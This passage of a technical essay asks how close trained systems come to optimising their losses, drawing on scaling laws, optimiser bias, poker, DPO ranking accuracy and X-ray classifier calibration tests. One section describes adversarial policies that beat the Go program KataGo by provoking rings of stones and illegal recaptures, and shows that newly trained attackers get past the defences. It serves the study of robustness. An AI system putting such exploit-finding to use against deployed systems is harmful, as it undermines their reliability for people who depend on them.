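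Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue from problems of this kind that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it runs, so a mouse that wants to reach the black hole behaves just like one that wanders at random. They ask how an observer could tell whether a tennis player's goal is to win the match or to win it within a certain time. They also add a second mouse, which makes the calculation very hard because each mouse's best move now depends on what it expects the other to do.

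The tennis question is serious because it raises the same problem as the narrower goal on the cliff grid, and a forecaster would care about the answer. The black hole is less damaging. Behaviour in that world gives no evidence about the mouse's wishes, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* already warns that a lack of evidence for a goal need not mean there is no goal. The general conclusion is also less radical than it sounds, because the two measures it targets or resembles are openly relative. Orseau and colleagues' measure depends on an observer's prior, and MEG depends on a choice of variables. Two observers who agree on the prior or the variables can still find out which description predicts better.

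An agent's ability is harder to account for. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the skill to achieve it. Everitt and colleagues, whose work Rajcic and Søgaard discuss, first estimate an agent's ability on separate tasks, then compare its behaviour with the best an agent of that ability could do.

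A score of this kind cannot establish that a system pursues a loss internally, because an endgame tablebase and a search program that plays the same moves would get identical scores. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* therefore combines probes of the model's internal representations with behavioural tests in which the experimenters alter the agent's surroundings or give it several goals at once.

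## How far trained and designed agents fall short of the optimum

A trained system is almost never exactly optimal for its training loss, so the size of the gap matters. For most systems the gap is unknown because nobody can compute the best possible strategy. In a few cases researchers have computed that strategy, or have trained opponents to search for weaknesses. The gaps they found range from negligible to nearly as large as possible.

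### Three sources of excess loss

Statisticians usually split a trained model's excess loss into three parts. Maier and colleagues compare four values of the expected loss on the real population. $L_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest that any function could have, and $L_{\text{class}}$ is the lowest that the network's architecture allows. $L_{\text{fit}}$ belongs to the parameter setting that has the lowest loss on the training data, and $L_{\text{trained}}$ belongs to the setting that training actually produced. Then

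$$L_{\text{trained}}-L_{\text{best}}=\underbrace{(L_{\text{class}}-L_{\text{best}})}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{(L_{\text{fit}}-L_{\text{class}})}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{(L_{\text{trained}}-L_{\text{fit}})}_{\text{optimisation error}}.$$

Approximation error arises because the architecture can't express the best function, and a larger network reduces it. Estimation error arises because the training data are a finite and perhaps biased sample, so more data or more representative data reduce it. Optimisation error arises because training doesn't reach the lowest training loss, and more computation usually reduces it.

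These remedies compete for the same budget. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) notes that a larger class of functions can raise estimation error through overfitting, and that more data increase the computation needed to reach a given level of optimisation error. Bottou and Bousquet, whose analysis *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) summarises, argue that when computing power is scarce, rough optimisation on all the data can beat precise optimisation on part of it. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do best to leave some optimisation error. Larger networks tend to have higher estimation error, but *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) points out that this is not always so.

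Maier and colleagues label all three terms as nonnegative, but optimisation error can be negative. Suppose the best possible reader of X-rays has a loss of 0.30 per image on real patients, and the best network of a certain design has 0.35. The network that fits the training images most closely has 0.50, because it has memorised quirks of the scanners. The developers stop training early and get a network with a loss of 0.42. Its approximation error is 0.05, its estimation error is 0.15 and its optimisation error is −0.08, which makes a total of 0.12. The optimisation error is negative because stopping early made the network better on patients, even though it fits the training images less closely. A network is optimal if the three errors add up to zero, so in principle it could be exactly optimal with nonzero estimation and optimisation errors that cancel, though this is unlikely.

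The formula also treats the population as fixed. A video recommender changes what its users like to watch, and so changes the cases on which its loss depends. Maier and colleagues mention this effect, called performativity, but leave it out of their analysis. When this effect is strong, the best strategy depends on which system is in use.

### The floor under a language model's loss

For language models, the nearest thing to a measurement of these errors is a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. The best-known fit comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

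$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimates a model's loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the next token, as the sum of a constant, a term that shrinks as the model gets larger, and a term that shrinks as the training data grows. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.94, of which the model-size term is 0.08 and the data term is 0.16. The model-size term corresponds roughly to approximation error. The data term mixes estimation and optimisation error, because a model that sees each token about once takes more training steps when it gets more data.

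According to the fit, the loss of models of this type would approach the constant 1.69 with unlimited size and data. If no predictor could achieve a lower loss on the text, then the constant measures how unpredictable the text is, and Chinchilla's regret is about 0.25 per token. The fit can't confirm this, because the constant would also include any weakness of the architecture or training method that persists at every scale.

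The constant is also an extrapolation, and it is sensitive to how the curve is fitted. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed part of the data from a published chart and obtained a constant of 1.82, along with different coefficients. On this fit, Chinchilla's excess loss is about 0.16, over a third less than under the original fit. Both constants apply only to one collection of text and one way of splitting it into tokens. Neither measures how far a chatbot is from the optimum of the later training stages, which use other objectives.

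### The optimiser's own preferences

Many settings of a large network's parameters may fit the training data equally well. The choice among them then falls to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters θ. The simplest optimiser, gradient descent, repeatedly takes a step of size h in the direction that lowers the loss E fastest:

$$\theta_{n+1}=\theta_n-h\nabla E(\theta_n).$$

A point that slid downhill continuously for a time h would follow a slightly different path. It would end at θ − h∇E + (h²/2)H∇E, plus smaller terms, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of E. The discrete step lacks the term in h². Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, looked for a different continuous path that the discrete steps do follow. If the point slides with velocity −∇E + h·f₁, where f₁ is an unknown correction, it ends at θ − h∇E + h²(f₁ + ½H∇E). This matches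 the discrete step if f₁ = −½H∇E, which is the same as −¼ times the gradient of ‖∇E‖². Gradient descent therefore approximately follows the continuous path for a modified loss,

$$\tilde E(\theta)=E(\theta)+\frac{h}{4}\,\lVert\nabla E(\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

The discrepancy after one step is of order h³, compared with h² for the original loss. The additional term penalises steep regions, and the penalty grows with the step size.

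Barrett and Dherin derived this modified loss from the training procedure alone, unlike the losses an observer can make up after seeing a system's behaviour. It has the same global minima as the original loss, but it can change which minimum training reaches. In their smallest example, a model multiplies its input by a·b and must output y when given x. Every pair with ab = y/x fits perfectly, and larger steps led to pairs with smaller a² + b². To check that the squared gradient was responsible, they added the penalty explicitly when training an image classifier, and its test accuracy improved.

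In the example with two parameters, however, which pair the optimiser reaches makes no difference to behaviour, because (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) define the same function. It matters in a network whose equally good settings handle new inputs differently. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes such a case in financial time-series forecasting, where changing the optimiser can produce a different function even when the test losses are statistically indistinguishable. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should choose optimisers for the kind of solution they lead to, as they already choose architectures, and not only for speed.

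Recent work has studied larger steps, for which the approximation above breaks down. Near the bottom of a bowl with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with step size h multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − hλ. If λ is greater than 2/h, every step overshoots by more than the last. *Rod Flow* (2026) gives the example of the loss √(1 + x²y²), which is lowest everywhere along both axes. The curvature at a point (x, 0) is x², so gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 can't settle at the minima on the x-axis that are more than 2 from the origin. It bounces until it reaches a flatter place. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) describes the averaged path of such a run as continuous descent within the region where the curvature is at most 2/h. The step size thus helps determine which strategies training can reach, and regret depends on those strategies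 if they are the comparison set.

Developers of large models seldom use plain gradient descent. Many add momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. According to *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026), momentum of strength β multiplies the penalty by (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 19 for the common choice of β = 0.9. The popular optimiser Adam rescales the step for each parameter separately, and its effect is less predictable. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) derives a correction involving the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Adam typically hinders the reduction of this sum, but it can penalise the sum instead, depending on the settings and the stage of training.

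*Watch Your Step* (2026) proves that Adam has no implicit regulariser of the usual kind for some schedules of step sizes, including a constant step size in some models. The schedule hardly affects how fast the loss eventually falls, so a developer could not tell from the loss curve whether such a regulariser exists. The proofs concern much simpler networks than a language model, but they undermine the hope that we can always describe a trained network as optimal for its training loss plus some simple penalty. Caplin and colleagues instead infer a "pseudo-cost" of learning from the network's behaviour.

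### Networks that match a known optimum

In small enough problems, training can reach the optimum or come very close. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks with a memory on 14 tasks whose best strategies they could calculate. In one task, a program picks a coin's bias at random, with every bias equally likely, and the network gives a probability of heads before each of 20 tosses. After k heads in n tosses, the best prediction is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so after three heads in four tosses it is two thirds. In other tasks, the network chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts and must balance learning about them against earning from the better one. An agent is called Bayes-optimal if it does best on average over everything the program might pick.

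For the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues measured how far the trained networks' probabilities were from the optimal ones. For the slot machines, they compared winnings, because several strategies can be equally good. On both measures, the networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agent, and separate training runs converged to the same behaviour.

The researchers also compared the inner workings of the trained network and the optimal predictor. To predict coin tosses optimally, a predictor needs only two counts, of heads and of tails. The researchers trained a second network to translate the trained network's memory into those counts, and the translated counts gave nearly the same predictions. Translating the counts back into the network's memory was less reliable. They suspect that the network stores more than it needs, such as the order of the tosses, so that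 several states of its memory correspond to the same pair of counts. This is good evidence that the networks keep track of uncertainty much as an optimal agent would. It doesn't show that they represent an objective, since a predictor can update its counts without one.

Mikulik and colleagues say their result requires an architecture that can express the optimal strategy and training that converges to it. When they replaced the agents' memory with a short window of recent observations, performance fell sharply. They trained the slot-machine players for 100 million steps on a problem with two options and 20 rounds. Larger problems may meet neither condition, and for most of them nobody could check whether the conditions were met.

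Even an exactly optimal agent is optimal only for its training distribution. In another of the coin tasks, the program favours coins that rarely land heads, and the optimal predictor starts by giving heads a one-in-six chance. On fair coins, this predictor's expected loss on the first toss is 0.99, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of one half. After ten heads in 20 tosses, it still puts the chance of heads at only 0.42. As *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) puts it, Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations "as if the uncertainty were known", so they don't become more cautious in unfamiliar surroundings.

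### Poker

The program Cepheus plays heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) measures its distance from perfect play by its exploitability, the amount by which its expected winnings fall short of the value of the game when it faces the opponent that does best against it. A perfect strategy has an exploitability of zero.

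Cepheus got its strategy from CFR+, a procedure in which two copies of a program play each other repeatedly. For each action at each decision point, the program keeps a running total of how much more that action would have won than the program's actual play. It then shifts toward the actions with the highest totals. The average of its strategies over all rounds approaches an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* reports that the game has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points and that the computation took 4,800 processors 68 days.

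*A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) gives the final exploitability as 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game, where the big blind is the unit of stakes. Bowling and colleagues had set one thousandth as their threshold for calling the game "essentially solved", and the reasoning behind it is simple. Imagine an opponent who plays the best possible counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That comes to about 61 million hands. Luck makes the result of a single hand vary with a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the smallest average advantage that such a lifetime could establish at 95% confidence is

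$$1.64\times\frac{5}{\sqrt{61{,}320{,}000}}\approx 0.00105\ \text{big blinds per game.}$$

This opponent should expect to win about 60,000 big blinds from Cepheus over the 70 years, but the standard deviation due to luck is about 39,000, so the opponent has a real chance of finishing behind.

Exploitability is a worst-case measure, so the bound holds against any mix of opponents. Cepheus may still not win as much as it could from each of them. For example, a strategy that bluffed constantly would win more against a player who folds too often. Cepheus is nearly optimal for a loss that measures its result against the most dangerous opponent, but it may have considerable regret for a loss that measures its winnings from a weak player.

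### Go

Go is too large to compute a program's exploitability, but researchers can put a lower limit on it by training an opponent to beat the program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) did this to KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and combines a neural network with a search whose size is measured in "visits" per move. With 64 visits, it already plays better than any human.

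The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It learned to steer KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, and then captured the whole ring. It won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo using 4,096 visits per move, and a stronger adversary could win even when KataGo used ten million visits. One of the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. A perfect player who takes each colour equally often wins at least half its games against any opponent. Against the first adversary, KataGo fell short of that minimum by close to the largest possible amount.

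*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already begun using, was to start a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The third was to replace KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, to test whether the architecture caused the weakness. The defended programs did well against the attacks they had practised on, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

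| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice positions (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions (December 2023 version) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
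| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much computing power as the program it beat. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but the rules forbid the recapture. KataGo's network receives an input that marks such moves as illegal, so it had the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

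The defences helped somewhat. At 4,096 visits per move, ring attacks won 97% of games against the undefended version but only 65% against the version of December 2023. Against the program from the nine rounds, the separately trained attacker won only 81% at 512 visits, even though KataGo is generally easier to beat when it searches less. But most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, and people can easily handle all of them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program doesn't learn to correct a blind spot that its only opponent shares. CFR+ also uses self-play, but it updates a separate total for every decision point in the game, including those that good players rarely reach. KataGo has to generalise from the positions that come up in its games, and neither those games nor its strength against ordinary opponents would have revealed the weakness.

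### How tuned language models rank answers

Developers often tune a language model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured the ranking accuracy of tuned models, which is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the models they examined scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

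A low score doesn't by itself show that a model is far from optimal, because the optimal model can also rank pairs wrongly. The penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps some of that model's rankings in place. If a share α of people prefer answer w to answer l, and β is the strength of the penalty, Chen and colleagues show that the perfectly optimised model π* satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(w)}{\pi^*(l)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

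Suppose the reference model gives the worse answer 100 times the probability of the better one, and β is 0.1. If 80% of people prefer the better answer, the last factor is 4¹⁰, or about a million, and the optimal model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. If only 60% prefer it, the factor is about 58, which is less than 100, so the optimal model still gives the worse answer a higher probability.

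With this formula, Chen and colleagues calculated the accuracy that perfect optimisation would give on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of paired answers. The result depends on β, so the table shows the median over a range of β values. The first two columns adjust for answer length. The last two use each answer's total probability, which tends to be lower for longer answers, and this lowers the scores because people often prefer the longer answer.

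| Model | Actual, adjusted for length | Ideal, adjusted for length | Actual, unadjusted | Ideal, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The gaps are large even after the adjustment. They don't show how well these models rank the pairs they learned from, though, since the training data of many public models is undocumented. To find that out, Chen and colleagues tuned three models of different sizes themselves, on a dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is

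$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}-\log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right]\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When the loss on held-out pairs was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. This result comes from one dataset and from models that are small by later standards, but the form of the loss helps explain it. The loss depends on how far training has moved the two answers apart relative to the reference model, so it can fall a long way before their order changes.

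Let c be the logarithm of the ratio of the worse answer's probability to the better answer's under the reference model. Chen and colleagues prove that the tuned model ranks the pair correctly exactly when the loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). Before training, the loss is 0.693. If β = 0.1 and the reference model makes the worse answer 100 times as probable as the better one, the loss has to fall to 0.489. An answer's probability is a product over all its tokens, so for long answers c can easily be 50, and then the loss has to fall to 0.007. If it falls only to 0.3, the tuned model still ranks the pair wrongly, because the worse answer is about e³⁹·⁵ times as probable as the better one, down from e⁵⁰ before training.

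Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the models had begun to overfit. A developer who wants a good model stops training before then, so this optimisation error is partly deliberate. Chen and colleagues also measured the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the tuned model's own answers to a baseline's. The win rate at first rose with ranking accuracy, but once the model had moved far from the reference, it fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The low accuracies are therefore strong evidence that tuned models are far from optimal for their preference loss, but they don't show that the models are bad at answering questions.

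### What a small average gap allows

KataGo combines very strong ordinary play with terrible play in rare positions, and simple arithmetic shows how much room a low average leaves for this. Let r be a strategy's regret in a particular case, and suppose that it is never negative and averages ε over the training distribution P. Cases with a regret of at least δ contribute at least δ times their probability to the average, so

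$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \delta\,P(r\ge\delta)\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad P(r\ge\delta)\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

If an agent's average regret is 0.001 and a regret of 0.5 or more counts as a serious mistake, then by Markov's inequality the agent makes serious mistakes in at most 0.2% of cases.

Now suppose the deployment distribution Q makes any case up to w times as likely as it was in training. The probability of a serious mistake can then also rise by a factor of up to w:

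$$Q(r\ge\delta)\ \le\ \frac{w\,\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

With w = 100, the limit rises from 0.2% to 20%. A strategy reaches this limit if its regret is exactly 0.5 in 0.2% of the training cases and zero in the rest, and deployment makes those 0.2% of cases 100 times as common. Ordinary changes in circumstances rarely do this, but an adversary looks for exactly these cases. Rings of stones are presumably rare in KataGo's practice games, and the adversary tries to produce one in every game it plays. If deployment includes cases that never occurred in training, no finite w exists, and the average regret in training implies nothing about those cases. This applies to the agent that learned its mazes with red doors and then meets blue ones, whatever goal it has learned.

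The condition that regret is never negative holds if the trained program is compared with the best response to each observation. If it is compared only with simple strategies, it may beat the best of them in some cases and lose badly in others, so its average regret can be zero even though serious mistakes are common. A language model that predicts text meets the condition when it is compared with the best possible prediction in each context. If the refitted scaling law gives the correct floor for the loss, Chinchilla's average excess loss of 0.16 is compatible with an excess of 1.6 or more in up to a tenth of contexts.

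Maier and colleagues claim that any nonzero error falsifies the assumption that a trained model satisfies its objective, and they base an argument about Goodhart's law on this. Unless the errors cancel, the claim is true of exact optimality, and Cepheus fails that standard too. Yet someone who assumed that Cepheus plays perfectly would correctly predict that no opponent could demonstrate an advantage over it in a lifetime of play. That prediction only requires the worst-case gap from perfect play to be small enough.

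Predicting a particular action also requires a clear gap between the best action and the alternatives, because a nearly optimal agent may take either of two actions that are almost equally good by the loss. If the best action is better than every alternative by at least δ, the agent can depart from it in at most a fraction ε/δ of all cases, which is 0.2% with the figures above. That is a tight limit on what the agent does routinely. But it does not limit how often the agent misses an action that the optimal strategy would take only once in 10,000 cases, because the agent could fail to take it every time and still have an average regret of 0.001. Low average regret therefore supports predictions of an agent's everyday behaviour much better than predictions of what it will do on a rare occasion.

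## Testing a trained model against its own loss

Nobody can compute CheXNeXt's regret against an ideal reader of chest X-rays, because there is no way to compute the lowest loss such a reader could reach. Caplin and colleagues instead trained the network on several losses and checked whether a version trained on one loss ever scored better on a second loss than the version trained on that second loss. The network clearly passed the first of their three tests, failed the second by a small margin, and passed the third so narrowly that the result is weak evidence.

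### Three weights for one task

The researchers used the weighted loss described earlier and set the weight β on pneumonia cases to 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99. An image with pneumonia then counts 2.3, 9 or 99 times as much as one without it. The highest weight is close to the one the network's developers chose.

Two training runs with the same loss give slightly different networks because training is partly random. To average out this variation, Caplin and colleagues trained about 400 networks for each weight (480 according to an appendix), and each run took roughly 90 minutes. Each run used 70% of the 112,120 images for training, 20% for deciding when to stop, and 10% for testing. An image's final score is the average from 96 networks that had it in their test portion, so no network scored an image it had trained on.

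The tests therefore evaluate an average of many networks. A hospital might well install a single network, which could do worse, particularly on the first test, because averaging reduces overconfidence.

### Scores that suit the loss

The first test is for loss calibration, the property that replacing every instance of one prediction with another fixed prediction never lowers the loss. Take all the images that the program scores at 0.30. If its loss would fall by giving every one of them 0.25 instead, the program is not loss calibrated. Write P(a, y) for the share of images with score a and true label y. The condition is that for every score a in use and every alternative a′,

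$$\sum_y P(a,y)\,L(a,y)\;\le\;\sum_y P(a,y)\,L(a',y).$$

The replacement has to cover all the images with a given score, because a record of scores and labels doesn't show whether the program could have told those images apart.

Earlier work in economics proves that a program meets this condition exactly when its scores could have come from an ideal agent that starts from the correct base rate, receives some evidence about each image, updates by Bayes' rule and gives the score with the lowest expected loss. For a program that meets the condition, we can construct such an agent by setting the agent's belief about each image to the actual pneumonia rate among images with the same score.

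For the weighted loss, the condition picks out a single score. If a fraction γ of some group of images show pneumonia, giving them all the score a has an average loss of −βγ log a − (1 − β)(1 − γ) log(1 − a). Setting the derivative to zero gives βγ/a = (1 − β)(1 − γ)/(1 − a), which leads to the formula given earlier:

$$a=\frac{\beta\gamma}{\beta\gamma+(1-\beta)(1-\gamma)}=\frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\beta-\gamma+2\beta\gamma}.$$

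At β = 0.99, a patient with the average risk of 1.27% should score 0.01257/(0.01257 + 0.00987), or about 0.56. The same patient should get very different scores under the other weights:

| Actual risk | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.27% | 0.013 | 0.029 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Caplin and colleagues sorted the images by score into ten equal groups and compared each group's average score with its actual pneumonia rate. At every weight, including the equal weighting of 0.5, the points lie close to the curve the formula predicts. They show this in a chart but give no numerical measure of the error. Each group has about 11,200 images. At the average pneumonia rate, that means only about 140 cases, and the groups with the lowest scores must have fewer, so small departures from the curve could be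 hidden in the chart.

Still, this is better evidence than behaviour alone usually provides. We couldn't tell from the decisions of the two doctors discussed earlier whether they believed illness was common or strongly disliked missing it. Here the researchers set the loss themselves, and they can get the true rate at each score from the data set's automatically generated labels, which they treat as correct. So they can tell that a score of 0.56 reflects a small risk and a heavy weight rather than a mistaken belief that most patients are ill.

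A program can pass this test without having learned much. One that gave every image a score of 0.56 would be loss calibrated at β = 0.99, even though it ignored the images. A program that fails can be fixed with one line of code that replaces each bad score with a better one. The test checks whether a program makes good use of the information in its own scores, but doesn't measure how much information it has extracted. Some networks do fail, however. Earlier studies found consistently overconfident image classifiers, and Caplin and colleagues suspect that theirs passes because they averaged many networks.

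### Better results from another loss

The second test concerns what the network learned. Each trained network demonstrates a feasible way to learn. So if the folk theory of machine learning is right, networks trained with β = 0.7 should never do better on the β = 0.99 loss than networks trained on that loss.

A fair comparison requires adjusting the scores first. A network trained with β = 0.7 gives the average patient a score of about 0.03, which is very poor under the β = 0.99 loss, but only because training with β = 0.7 puts scores on a different scale. Caplin and colleagues used the formula to convert each score to the probability behind it, then converted that probability to the best score under the other loss.

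For a single network, this conversion only adds a constant of about 3.75 to the score's log-odds, and the last layer of such a network normally adds a constant there already. So a network trained with β = 0.99 could have represented the strategy of one trained with β = 0.7, including the adjusted scores, but training did not produce that strategy.

This is the resulting matrix of losses. Each row uses one loss to compare all three sets of networks, and the entries are in hundredths:

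| Loss used for the comparison | Trained with β = 0.7 | Trained with β = 0.9 | Trained with β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| β = 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| β = 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

The networks trained with β = 0.7 have the lowest values on all three losses, and those trained with β = 0.99 have the highest, even on the loss they were trained on. Under the folk theory, the lowest number in each row would belong to the networks trained on that row's loss, but this is true only of the first row.

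The differences are tiny. The networks trained on the β = 0.9 loss do worse on it than the β = 0.7 networks by 0.003 out of 3.352, or about 0.1%. The networks trained on the β = 0.99 loss do worse on it than the β = 0.7 networks by 0.005 out of 1.370, or about 0.4%. These percentages make the failure look a little smaller than it is, because training removes only a modest part of the loss. A program that gave every image the same score, using the best single score for each loss, would have losses of about 4.02, 3.67 and 1.54 in the three rows. Training with β = 0.99 therefore lowered the loss by about 0.17, and switching to the β = 0.7 networks lowers it by another 3% of that amount. The corresponding figure for β = 0.9 is 1%.

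To see whether chance could explain the pattern, the researchers resampled the images 10,000 times and measured how much the matrix entries varied. They rejected the folk theory with p = 0.001, even after a conservative correction for multiple comparisons. Such small differences can be statistically significant because all the networks are scored on the same images, which cancels most of the random variation in image difficulty. The resampling accounts only for the choice of images. It doesn't directly show how much the matrix would change if all the networks were retrained, although averaging over 96 networks per image should limit this.

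The folk theory therefore fails as a claim about exact optimality, and in a consistent direction, but it holds up well as an approximation, at least against these rivals. Because the comparison set has only three members, the shortfall of 0.005 is a lower limit on the regret of the β = 0.99 networks, and their regret against everything the architecture can express might be far larger. The direction of the failure also matters to developers, who usually set the weights to match how bad they think each error is. A later study of utility weights examines this.

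### A cost that nobody observes

The third test allows the algorithm to treat some ways of learning as more expensive than others. A pseudo-cost is an unobserved cost of learning that, added to the loss, makes the trained model's behaviour look optimal. It need not correspond to money or computing time. Let G_mn be the entry in row m and column n of the loss matrix, and let K_n be the pseudo-cost of what the networks trained on loss n have learned. The observed choices are optimal if

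$$G_{mm}+K_m\;\le\;G_{mn}+K_n\qquad\text{for all } m \text{ and } n.$$

Under this model, the β = 0.7 networks can do better on every loss, provided they also have higher costs. But reassigning networks among the losses in a cycle cannot lower the total loss. For example, swapping the networks for two losses leaves the total cost unchanged, so no choice of costs could explain a fall in the total loss.

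Caplin and colleagues illustrate a failure with made-up numbers. Suppose the first algorithm has a loss of 1 under its own loss function and the second has a loss of 0.5 under its own. If each is scored by the other's loss function instead, the losses become 0 and 1. The total falls from 1.5 to 1, so these algorithms can't both be balancing loss against a fixed cost.

For the X-ray networks, the exchange between β = 0.7 and β = 0.9 comes closest to failing the test. In units of 10⁻⁵, swapping in the β = 0.9 networks raises the β = 0.7 loss by 2.548, and swapping in the β = 0.7 networks lowers the β = 0.9 loss by 2.529. The total rises by 0.019, so the networks pass, but the margin is under 1% of either change. The rounded entries in the matrix above are too coarse to show this and give the wrong sign (2 − 3 = −1). Every other cycle raises the total by more than 5.

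The test does not reject the pseudo-cost model at any significance level, because the best estimate satisfies it. But only 53% of the resampled data sets satisfy it exactly, so the data are about as compatible with a small violation of the model as with satisfying it by a small margin.

They reply that the model could have failed the test. Any other assignment of the three sets of networks to the three losses would have violated the condition, so the model didn't pass because the test was lax. Four of the five other assignments raise the total loss by roughly 5 to 7 units. The reply is convincing for those four, and it shows that the networks trained with β = 0.99 belong with their own loss once costs are allowed. The fifth assignment swaps the β = 0.7 and β = 0.9 networks and raises the total by only 0.019. If the data had come out that way round, the test would have rejected the model by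 the same 0.019, and a different sample of images could easily have reversed the result.

The inequalities also limit what the pseudo-costs can be. If the pseudo-cost for β = 0.99 is set to zero, the pseudo-cost for β = 0.9 must be between about 4.5 and 9.9 units, and the one for β = 0.7 must be between 2.529 and 2.548 units higher than the one for β = 0.9. So the implied pseudo-cost rises as the weight on pneumonia falls. Caplin and colleagues find this sensible, because a lower weight makes the far more common images without pneumonia matter more, so learning more about them is worth a higher pseudo-cost.

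It is unclear whether such a cost explains the failure of the second test or is merely fitted to it. The claim that such costs exist is more testable than a loss written down after seeing a system's behaviour, because the same costs have to work under every loss, and the made-up example shows that sometimes no costs do. However, the researchers inferred the costs from the same discrepancies that the costs are supposed to explain, and a freely chosen cost can accommodate a consistent preference for the β = 0.7 networks.

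In the working-paper version of the study, Caplin and colleagues suggest testing the pseudo-costs by comparing them with running time, energy use or the number of passes through the data. They also propose that the choice of loss can affect how far learning goes, because the training code reduces its step size when the loss on the validation images stops improving. If the β = 0.7 networks turned out to train for longer, the cost would correspond to something real. Another check would be to fit costs to three weights and see whether a fourth satisfies the inequalities. The fourth could be equal weights, which the calibration chart includes but the loss matrix leaves out.

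Until someone runs such checks, simpler explanations remain possible. With β = 0.99, the 1.27% of images that show pneumonia carry about 56% of the total weight, so the network learns largely from about 1,400 images. That could make its estimates noisier without any real cost being involved. The third test weakly supports the claim that the network is optimal for some loss, namely its training loss plus a suitable pseudo-cost. None of the tests provides evidence about whether the network represents an objective internally.

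### When simple corrections cannot lower the loss

Computer scientists reached a condition very close to loss calibration while studying why networks that are far from perfect predictors often give trustworthy probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 40% happen 40% of the time. For a proper loss, this is the same as loss calibration.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) considers corrections that depend only on a program's output, such as changing every 0.7 to 0.6. It shows that a program is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such correction lowers its expected loss. This is a local kind of optimality, because a program can achieve it while missing any amount of the information in its input.

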